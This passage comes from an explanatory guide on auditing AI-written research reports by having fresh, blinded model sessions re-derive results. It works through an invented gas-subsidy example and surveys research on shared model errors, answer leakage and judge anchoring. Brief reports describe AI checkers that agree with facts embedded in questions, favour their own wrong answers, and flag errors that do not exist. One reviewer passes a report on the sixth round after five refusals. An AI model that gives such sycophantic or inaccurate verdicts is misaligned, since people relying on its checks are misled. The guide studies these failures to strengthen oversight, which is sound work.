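| Questions with several short answers, F1 | 39% | 46% | – | 48% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, by two to seven points. Giving each question its own prompt made no consistent further difference. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, and the tables include no margins of error, so the finding that hiding the draft helps is more believable than the size of the improvement.

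For the biographies, using a separate prompt to compare each new answer with the draft and mark inconsistencies raised the score from 63.7% to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft produced. An auditor should therefore treat the comparison as a separate task.

The paper also reports that only about 17% of the names in the model's original Wikidata lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. This supports asking small questions, but it is little evidence for hiding the answer, because recalling where one person was born is easier than listing politicians from a city. With the draft hidden and the questions answered together, the checks removed about three quarters of the wrong names from the average Wikidata list, but also about a third of the correct ones.

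A question can itself reveal the answer. With the draft hidden, precision on the Wikipedia lists was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions that contained the claimed fact. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

Chain-of-Verification relied on the model's internal knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method can confirm a wrong answer if it has no outside data. To check a research report, the fresh session needs the evidence.

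### The procedure

1. Write down the question and how close an answer must be to count as a match.
2. Copy the evidence that the checker may use into a new folder.
3. Make sure that the report, its figures and any earlier verdicts are in no file the checker can reach.
4. Start a fresh session and have it compute the result with code.
5. Save the answer, the code and the session's log.
6. Only then compare the answer with the report's.
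7. If they differ, go through both calculations from the start and find the first step where they diverge.

The question should specify the quantity, the group and the period without hinting at the result. "Did the subsidy cut gas use by about 12%?" reveals the answer, and "How much gas did the subsidy save?" implies that there was a saving. A better question for the invented report is "How did the subsidy change mean gas use in the homes that received it, between the last winter before the subsidy and the winter of 2024–25?"

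If a question doesn't specify which quantity to calculate, two sessions can give different answers without either making a mistake. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sessions in which people with no training in data visualisation asked ChatGPT for charts. One problem they recorded was that ChatGPT alternated between sums, averages and medians from one session to the next, and sometimes didn't disclose which it had used.

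The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the new answer, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept 10.8% as close enough to 12%. A checker using the same method on the same data should get a figure that rounds to 12%. The tolerance should be wider for a checker that chooses its own method. The auditor can set it by asking how large a difference would change the government's decision.

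Earlier verdicts must be removed because they can sway a new judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests this by giving a judge model a fixed answer to grade, along with a random score presented as a genuine earlier evaluation. According to its title, such scores compromise the judge's independence. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that anchoring to supplied reference material was the clearest of the failures it tested in models marking physics work. Both papers study grading, so they support removing verdicts and reference answers but don't measure how well re-derivation works.

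Saving the re-derived answer before comparing it with the report's stops anyone from adjusting it to match. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a stricter version for AI benchmarks, in which evaluators commit to their scores on a blockchain before anything is revealed. For most audits, a time-stamped copy held by a second person would be enough.

It is best to re-derive one result at a time. The developer's report on *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a system of cooperating AI agents, argues that a verifier asked to solve an entire problem again can introduce a second chain of errors. Apodex's verifiers therefore receive one claim with its evidence. The argument is plausible for a 60-page report, where a fresh session could make many errors unrelated to the headline result. But a checker that receives the claim has also seen the answer, so the auditor should turn the claim into an open question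 before asking for a re-derivation.

If the answers differ, the new one may be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judge models answer a question themselves before grading someone else's answer. Their grading improved when their own answer was right but got worse when it was wrong, because they marked down answers that may have been correct.

The first step where two calculations differ is easiest to find if both list their intermediate results. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that records each step in a ledger, along with the earlier steps it depends on. A verifier receives one step and those earlier steps, then tries to derive the result another way or tests it on special cases. An auditor can do the same with the first step that differs, and can leave out both results to hide which one is being tested.

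### What to hand over

The evidence in the folder determines which kinds of error the check can detect. Suppose that the invented dataset also includes similar homes that received no subsidy, and that the figures below are already adjusted for temperature:

| Homes | Mean gas use before | Mean gas use after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidised | 1,500 cubic metres | 1,320 cubic metres | −12% |
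| Comparison | 1,500 cubic metres | 1,425 cubic metres | −5% |

The report compared the subsidised homes before and after the subsidy. If the auditor describes that method to a fresh session, the session should calculate (1,500 − 1,320) / 1,500 and get 12%. This version of the check finds mistakes in carrying out the method. If the report's code had applied the wrong exclusion rule, the fresh session would probably get a different mean. But it would repeat any flaw in the method itself, because the auditor told it which method to use. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that recomputing a result verifies the computation but doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

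If the fresh session receives only the question and the dataset, it has to choose a method. It may notice that gas use also fell by 5% in the comparison homes, perhaps because prices rose, and subtract that from the 12%:

(1,500 − 1,320) / 1,500 − (1,500 − 1,425) / 1,500 = 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points

The subtraction assumes that the subsidised homes would also have cut their use by 5% without the subsidy. That may be wrong, because people who apply for insulation may already be trying to save gas. Still, the mismatch would point the auditor to the inference that the subsidy caused the whole fall (entry 31.2 in the claim list), which tracing would not have tested. This version won't always expose a poor method, because the session could also choose the before-and-after method again and return 12%.

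The question also has to define the quantity, because two sessions can find the same difference and report different percentages. The 7-point difference here is 105 cubic metres. Another session might divide this by 1,425, the use expected without the subsidy, and report 7.4%.

A session that receives only the question also has to find its own evidence, so this tests the choice of evidence too. The session might use regional gas statistics or evaluations of similar schemes, and discover that the supplied dataset leaves out homes that switched to electric heating. But it may also find figures for other years or other homes, which makes a different answer harder to interpret and slower to trace.

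| What the checker receives | Errors the check can expose | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question, data and the report's method | Slips in execution | The method and the data |
| Question and data | Slips and a poor method | The data |
| Question only | Slips, a poor method and a poor choice of evidence | The question |

An auditor would normally provide the method for the 12 computed numbers behind the invented headline, since the aim is to find out whether the system calculated what it described. The 6 inferences need a session that has only the question and the data. The headline should be checked both ways, in separate sessions, because a session that has already checked it one way may be influenced by its earlier answer.

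The auditor should describe the method in words and leave out the report's code, because running it again would repeat any mistake in it. The auditor should also remove any results from the description, since methods sections often contain them. For example, a sentence explaining that the exclusion rule "left the 12% fall unchanged" would reveal the answer.

### Recomputing finds errors that agree with everything

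Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows what recomputing can add to consistency checks. The study tested CrossAudit, which audits work written by one company's model using fixed programs and a model from another company. The programs check, among other things, that every number in a report matches the file it cites.

Dong built 74 small packages from scientific coding problems. Each contained a program, its inputs, a log, a result file and a one-paragraph report. A second copy of each package contained one planted error. In 49 of these copies, the files disagreed, for example because the report had two digits swapped. In the other 25, the same thousandfold or 5% error appeared in the log, the result file and the report, so it could be detected only from the code.

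The fixed checks flagged all 49 disagreements, none of the 25 consistent errors and none of the clean packages. An OpenAI model that read each package four times flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors. It gave a sound reason for 21 of them, usually after calculating the value from the code and the inputs. For example, one report gave 1000 for a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, but the model calculated 1. The other two flags were based on wrong calculations.

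The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. On inspection, 8 of those flags identified real flaws that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a report that named the wrong source for the program's inputs. The other 4 were wrong, including one for a syntax error that didn't exist.

The model could see the reported value throughout, so these results support recomputation but don't show whether hiding the answer helps. Seeing the answer may even have helped, because it gave the model a specific figure to refute. The packages were also tiny compared with a research report, and the errors were planted. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated the findings.

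Running the programs again caught 70 of the 74 planted errors. The other four errors affected results so close to zero that the wrong values still passed the comparison. The comparison used the default settings of a standard Python function, which treat 0.000000002 and 0.000000000002 as equal, although the first is a thousand times larger. For very small results, the auditor should set the tolerance as a percentage of the value.

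The wording of the task also affects what the model flags. In a companion study of scientific code, the same model read 81 defective and 150 correct programs, each meant to carry out one step of a research problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly because they didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt asked only about the step, it flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but the share of defective programs it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

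A third study shows why the checker should calculate with code when the evidence is a dataset. Dong made 280 tables of 120 rows each and planted one fault in half of them. A simple program, written from the description of the columns, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The model flagged 65 faulty tables and 4 clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables.

The model found some errors that the program had no rule for. In one table, it caught a value in the wrong unit because atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have a mean radius of 1.6. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with outcome values shuffled between rows. Finding either fault requires comparing many rows. One line of code finds the duplicates, but the program also missed the shuffled values.

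Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the same tables. It flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones, and in at least 48 of those cases it misstated a basic fact such as the number of rows. The invented dataset would hold far more than 120 rows, so a session that read the meter readings without calculating anything could produce a fluent but worthless answer. The auditor can use the saved code to confirm that the session calculated the result.

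### How the answer leaks

Leakage happens when the report's answer reaches a checker that was meant to work without it. Dong's attempt at a blinded review failed this way. GPT-6 Astra had reviewed the project's reports under prompts that stated the claimed results. It refused to pass one report five times, then passed it in the sixth round. Dong then submitted that report again, with a prompt that left out every figure and earlier verdict and asked the reviewer to compute the result first. But the prompt also listed the files to use, and two of them contained the figures, including the project's record of the claim under review.

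The reviewer agreed with the report, but nobody can tell whether it calculated the result or copied it, so Dong accepts that the agreement establishes nothing. The review did raise six substantive points that the previous six rounds had missed, including a count of 71 where the data gave 67. The new prompt may have led to these findings, or a seventh round might have found new problems anyway. Later prompts also left out the conclusions, but they still listed the report and told the reviewer to derive the result before reading it. Dong doesn't count this as blinding because it depends on the reviewer obeying the instruction.

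Information left out of a prompt can also leak if the files still contain it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, was meant to hide each entry's web address so that a tool couldn't just open the link. The developers removed the address when they sent an entry to a tool but left it in the stored files. One script read those files directly and put some addresses into prompts. This affected at most 7 of 1,119 entries in any main result, and the developers now remove the address when they create the entry.

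An auditor should likewise start with an empty folder and copy in only what the checker needs. Deleting the report from the original project folder is riskier because the answer may remain in a chart, a notebook's saved output, an old file version or a name such as `headline_12pct`. In one of Dong's rating studies, the first sheet showed item identifiers and the sheet's name to the raters. Dong removed them and repeated the rating, and the result held.

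The auditor should also check which files the checker's tools can open. As described earlier, Song had no record of which directory GPT-5.4 could read during its reviews. In *OpenSkill* (2026), a fresh session tests another session's work without seeing that session's conversation or code, but the two share a working environment and its output files. Sharing those files suits a test of the outputs, but in a re-derivation it would let the checker open the file containing the result.

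Before starting the session, the auditor can search the folder for the headline figure in several forms, such as "12%", "0.12", "0.88" and "1,320". A match isn't always a leak, because a raw meter reading can be 1,320 by coincidence. The search won't find a figure inside an image, so someone should check every chart or leave charts out.

Web search can also expose the answer. A session looking for background on the subsidy could find the published report, the ministry's press release or a newspaper article about the 12%. If the auditor has supplied the data, the session can work offline. If the session has to find its own evidence, the auditor should block the pages known to report the result, save a list of everything the session opens and discard the run if any page contained the 12% figure.

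The model may also have memorised the answer from its training data. HALLMARK's dataset includes canary strings, which are unique strings of characters. A model that reproduces one has memorised that part of the data. No model reproduced one in the published results, but a model can memorise a finding without memorising an arbitrary string beside it. Dong likewise could not rule out memorisation in the studies of general-purpose code, because the benchmarks were old.

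Two tests that none of these studies tried can help show whether a session is recalling the result instead of deriving it. The first is to ask a separate session for the result without giving it the data. If it answers 12%, the report was probably in the model's training data. The second is to change a copy of the data. Multiplying the subsidised homes' later readings by 1.1 raises their mean to 1,452 cubic metres, so the before-and-after fall becomes 3.2%. A session that still reports 12% isn't getting its answer from the data.

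### How much hiding the answer helps

Very little controlled evidence shows that hiding the answer helps a checker find more errors. Chain-of-Verification includes one of the few direct comparisons, but it used a 2023 model without tools on short factual questions. No published study appears to have given the same checker the evidence behind a long research report, with and without the report's answer, and compared how many errors it found.

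Newer systems often include blinding without measuring its effect. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to play three roles. One copy answers a question from a set of documents, another turns the answer into questions, and a third, the checker, answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. Any mismatch counts against the first copy and the checker in training. On two tests of whether answers stay faithful to their documents, the average score rose from 55% to 75%. The main experiments vary the reward and which roles the training updates, but they don't include a checker that can see the answer, so the improvement could come from the training or from splitting the answer into questions rather than from blinding.

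Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did test the difference, and hiding the answer made the check worse. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. The same models then checked those answers in fresh sessions, using several methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The figures are averages over five datasets:

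| How the model checked the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the answer and judged it | 72.9% | 55.5% |
| Solved the question again without seeing the answer, then compared | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Wrote down what the image showed, then judged the answer | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Measured one detail on which two possible answers differed | 39.5% | 61.2% |

Solving the question again failed as a check because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. When the original answer was wrong, the new one matched or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. Wrong answers were accepted at an even higher rate, which suggests that the comparison also accepted some of them when the new answer was different.

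These were small models interpreting images, without code or new evidence, so the result may not carry over to a strong model calculating from gas-meter data. A session that calculates is less likely to misread the evidence in the same way, although it can still choose the same poor method. The experiment does show that a blind checker isn't necessarily better. Withholding the answer rules out copying and takes little extra work once the auditor has prepared the folder. A match is stronger evidence when the two sessions were unlikely to make the same mistake.

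The most successful method in the table also includes a way to settle a mismatch. The model first solves the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it turns the difference into a neutral question about one detail of the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and the model then decides which answer the observation supports. With this method, the model still accepted two in five wrong answers, and on one of the five datasets its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary checking.

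In the invented report, the 12% fall and the 7-point effect differ because only the second accounts for the change in homes without a subsidy. The auditor can ask another fresh session how mean gas use changed in those homes, without mentioning the subsidy or either result. If that session also finds a 5% fall, the report needs a reason for attributing the full 12% to the subsidy.

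## What agreement and disagreement between derivations show

If a fresh session works from the gas-meter data without seeing the report and also gets 12%, the match is some evidence that the figure is right, because the session can't have copied it. The evidence is weaker the more easily both sessions could have made the same mistake. Two sessions of one model share their training and tend to choose the same methods, and models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text.

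### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whichever output most versions give. Engineers estimated the system's reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

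Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked their results against a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

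About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned in the original paper that a result from one small program might not extend to others.

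In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

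One geometry mistake caused most of the overlap. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can cover them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Both experiments counted every input on which two programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. In an audit, a shared error does more harm when the second session produces the same wrong number, because the auditor then sees a match.

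### What a match is worth

Three quantities determine what an auditor can conclude. Let e be the share of the report's numbers that are wrong, r the chance that a fresh session reproduces a sound number, and s the chance that it reproduces a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a number is wrong after a match is

e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × r)

and after a mismatch it is

e × (1 − s) / (e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × (1 − r))

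Suppose that 10% of the numbers are wrong and that the fresh session reproduces 90% of the sound ones. These inputs are invented, as are the two values of s below. Out of 1,000 numbers, 900 are sound and 100 are wrong:

| | s = 0.05 | s = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches | 810 sound, 5 wrong | 810 sound, 60 wrong |
| Chance of error after a match | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Mismatches | 90 sound, 95 wrong | 90 sound, 40 wrong |
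| Chance of error after a mismatch | 51% | 31% |

Before the check, each number had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the fresh session rarely repeats mistakes, a match lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it repeats 60% of them, a match lowers the chance only to 6.9%. In general, a match multiplies the odds that a number is sound by r/s, where r is the chance of a match when the number is sound and s is the chance of a match when it is wrong. This ratio is 18 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If s equals r, a match doesn't change the odds.

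Mismatches are just as easy to misread. At s = 0.6, the report is right and the re-derivation is wrong in 69% of them. At either value of s, an auditor who replaced the report's number after every mismatch would replace 90 correct numbers with wrong ones.

The starting error rate matters too. If the invented headline had a 30% chance of error before the check and s were 0.6, a match would lower that chance only to 22%.

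### How often a second model repeats a wrong answer

The best-known evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared their wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

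Newer results look similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The 60% can't be used directly as s, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. If the second model gets the question right, the auditor sees a mismatch. If the second model failed on half of the first model's errors and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, s would be 0.3. Multiple-choice tests also limit the number of possible wrong answers, which makes chance matches more likely. In a calculation, two random slips will rarely produce the same number, but two sessions that apply the same wrong method to the same data will get the same result.

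Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, come closer to measuring s for two different models. They asked models trivia and science questions with free-form answers and looked for mistakes that a model repeated every time. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did this, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The denominator includes questions that Llama answered correctly, as it should for s. But the 9.6% doesn't count questions on which Llama made the same mistake only some of the time, so the chance of a match in a single run would be somewhat higher.

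The risk seems much greater when a model checks itself. In the medical-image study described in the previous section, when a model solved a question again, it repeated or came close to its original error in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues also had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session that didn't show which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, and the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At the low end of that range, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own.

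The judges evaluated the answers blind, so favoritism toward their own work can't explain the result. More likely, a model misreads the same image the same way twice. At s = 0.79, with the other invented inputs unchanged, a match would lower the chance of error only from 10% to 8.9%. None of these studies measured s for numbers that a model calculates from a dataset using code.

### Why five repeats are not five witnesses

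One match is weak evidence, and running the same derivation five times may add little to it, because the model has the same tendencies in every run. If each run had a new, independent chance of making or avoiding the mistake, five matches at s = 0.6 would cut the chance of error to 1.4%. In the extreme case, where the model always reproduces the same 60% of the wrong numbers and the same 90% of the sound ones, the first match leaves a 6.9% chance of error and the next four don't change it.

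Real models can be close to this extreme. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to the question and a part that varied from run to run. For the typical model, the common part accounted for about 91% of the variation in errors. N answers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

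N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.906, five answers from one model are worth 1.08 and thirty are worth 1.10. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so five models are worth about 1.5.

The random errors were independent across answers, but the answers varied around the same wrong value. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. These models had no data and no tools, so their errors were mostly bad guesses about the world. A session that calculates from meter readings should make fewer errors of that kind, but repeating it won't help if it chooses the same method every time.

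Some error detectors rely on the differences between repeated answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks a model the same question several times and flags statements that the other answers don't support. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

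If ten sessions all return 12%, the entropy of their answers, H, is 0. If five return 12% and five return 7%, H is 0.69. High entropy is a useful warning because a model that invents a date or a name often invents a different one each time, and measuring it doesn't require a source. But low entropy shows only that the model is consistent, so it can't be used to tell a well-known fact from a fixed misconception.

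Tan and colleagues measured this weakness. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They scored detectors by the chance of rating a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between answers and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores are largely due to the definition, which selects errors with no variation in meaning.

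More worryingly, they also found that in larger models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this pattern holds for today's much stronger models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. An auditor can reasonably run a derivation twice to catch an occasional slip, but after that, a different kind of check would be more useful than a third or fourth run.

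### Making a shared error less likely

To lower s, the auditor has to change whatever might have caused the error. Superficial changes have little effect. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that making the models' answers more random changed the average error by at most about 1%.

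A different method helps if it avoids the step that went wrong. A program that compared angles directly couldn't make the students' mistake with cosines. For the invented report, a session could estimate how much extra gas each home burns for every degree of cold, before and after the insulation, instead of comparing average gas use in two winters. But a different method will also reproduce fewer sound numbers, so the auditor will have more mismatches to investigate. If s fell to 0.1 and r to 0.7, a number that matched would have only a 1.6% chance of being wrong, but a mismatch would mean an error only 25% of the time.

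Different evidence matters most when the data may be wrong. If the invented dataset labels some cubic-foot readings as cubic metres, every session that reads the file will probably reproduce the error, whatever its model or method. Billing records from the gas suppliers could reveal the error, unless they came from the same file.

Using a model from a different developer for the second derivation helps, but less than you might expect, because models from different developers often make errors on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models they tested,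 errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

A second strong model is usually a better checker than a weak one, although the weak one may be more independent. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much smaller open models, which suggests that a small model would seldom repeat the report's mistake in a re-derivation. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would often fail to reproduce a correct number. Song's mixed pair of reviewers found more planted errors than two reviews by Claude, which supports using a second strong model.

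Adding more models can't remove every shared error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 companies. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%, so even an estimate based on measured correlations can understate the risk that every model in a large group is wrong.

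A person may be a more independent check on a model than another model is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, and people share errors too, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A person's time is best used on the choices that a model is likely to make the same way every time. For the invented headline, an energy economist who hasn't seen the report could choose the method and the comparison group, and a fresh session could then do the calculation.

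### Settling a mismatch

Suppose the auditor gives a fresh session the report's stated method and gets 9% instead of 12%. The auditor should compare the two calculations in the order below, because an early difference changes everything after it. The early comparisons are also quick and often need no new calculation.

| Compare | Question | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | Do both figures describe the same quantity, homes, period and baseline? | Yes |
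| Inputs | Did both sessions read the same version of the same files, in the same units? | Yes |
| Exclusions | Which records did each session leave out? | The report's system kept 9,200 homes and the fresh session kept 8,500 |
| Method | Did both use the same adjustments and formula? | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Does each result follow from the step before it? | Yes |

If the definitions differ, both answers may be correct. The 7 percentage points and 7.4% in the previous section described the same saving, so no later comparison would have found an error.

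Here the exclusions differ, because the report's code required only six months of readings instead of the stated ten. The looser cut-off admits homes that lack some winter readings, so they appear to have used less gas. To test this explanation, the auditor changes only the exclusion rule in the fresh session's code. If the result moves from 9% to 12%, the rule explains the whole gap, and the report's figure is wrong by its stated method. If the result moves only to 11%, the auditor has to look for another difference.

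Running a third session and accepting whichever answer gets two votes removes isolated mistakes. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But a group fails only when at least two of its programs fail, so the remaining failures are the ones that programs shared.

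Voting can also do worse than one good model. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can work even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered and the right ones agree. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, more samples only add votes for it. In the invented case, a third session that also used the six-month rule would have given the report's 12% a majority.

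Letting the sessions argue until they agree is no better. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error the answers shared. The auditor would still have the wrong number and would no longer see the disagreement that pointed to a problem. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own checks as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the model's check.

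A third session is more useful if it answers a neutral question about the step where the calculations differ, such as how many homes have at least ten months of readings. The audit record should give the reason for the mismatch and the evidence for it, not just how many sessions reached each figure. If the mismatch comes from two defensible choices of method, the record should include both figures. If the auditor can't find the cause, the number stays unresolved, and the report shouldn't base its headline finding on it.

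## Repeating the work: new runs, new data and formal proofs

An auditor can confirm a number by re-deriving it, without running the report's own code or looking beyond its data. Replication, which repeats the work itself, covers at least four different tests, and a result can pass one and fail another.

| What the auditor does | What it can expose | Errors that survive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the same code on the same data in a clean environment | Missing files, manual edits, numbers the code doesn't produce | Every bug and poor choice in the code |
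| Runs the same code with new random seeds | A result that depended on a lucky draw | The same bugs and choices |
| Writes the analysis anew for the same data | Bugs, and results that hinge on one choice | Faults in the data |
| Collects new data | A finding that was true only of the original sample | An unfair comparison, if the new study keeps it |

A clean environment is a computer that holds only the supplied files and the listed software. Running the invented insulation report's code there might show that the 12% figure depends on a file the system didn't supply. It wouldn't reveal the wrong exclusion rule, because code that keeps homes with only six months of readings will return 12% on every machine. Code often fails even this easy test. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, cite a study by Pérignon and colleagues in which rerunning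 the code of 168 research teams on the same raw data reproduced their exact results only 52% of the time.

New seeds matter only if the analysis involves chance, for example because it draws a random sample of homes. The auditor should run several and report the average and spread rather than the best result. An AI agent's search is also partly random. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, restarted a research agent from the same point on two data tasks. It got back to its original score in 9 of 30 trials on one task and 16 of 30 on the other. The original scores were real, but they are weak evidence of what the agent would achieve on its next attempt.

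New data can overturn a result that the system computed correctly. Suppose the ministry collects readings from another region and finds a fall of only 4%. The original 12% may still be right for the first homes, perhaps because the earliest applicants had the draughtiest houses, but it would then be a mistake to apply it to everyone else.

### Turning claims into tests

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that audits papers written by AI agents against their accompanying repositories (folders of code and results). ReAgent automates the first kind of repeat and also reads the code.

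In the static stage, ReAgent checks claims without running any code. It records each claim's method, dataset, settings, metric and reported result. It reads the project's instructions and main scripts, then the code that should implement the claim, and looks for mismatches such as a missing method or test data that leaked into training. If checking a claim requires running code, ReAgent specifies what to execute and what output to expect.

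In ReAgent's dynamic stage, one agent plans each test and another installs the software, fetches the data and runs the experiment. The second agent may correct a file path but may not change the method. Each tested claim is recorded as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. A claim is blocked when an obstacle prevents a proper test, so that the obstacle isn't mistaken for evidence against the claim. In one repository, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final stage of the experiment. That gave an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and ReAgent recorded the claim as blocked.

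The researchers began with 188 repositories from one research system. They set aside 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and audited the other 96 by hand, using Claude models to suggest possible problems. They found a mismatch between paper and code in 28. They then compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, using GPT-5.4 for both:

| | ReAgent | Codex |
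| --- | --- | --- |
| Right about whether the code matched the paper | 78.1% | 41.7% |
| Mismatched repositories found | 82.1% | 67.9% |
| Experiments run to completion | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| Right about whether the results reproduced | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Right about both | 70.8% | 35.4% |

ReAgent's 78.1% accuracy is only 7.3 percentage points higher than a checker would have scored by calling every repository sound, because 68 of the 96 had no mismatch. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, 23 of them correctly, while Codex flagged 66, 19 of them correctly. ReAgent is a good way to decide which code a person should read, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms.

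In eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers, the code didn't match the paper. A rerun alone would have passed all eight, but ReAgent's static stage caught seven, which is the best argument for having both stages.

### How far automated reproduction has come

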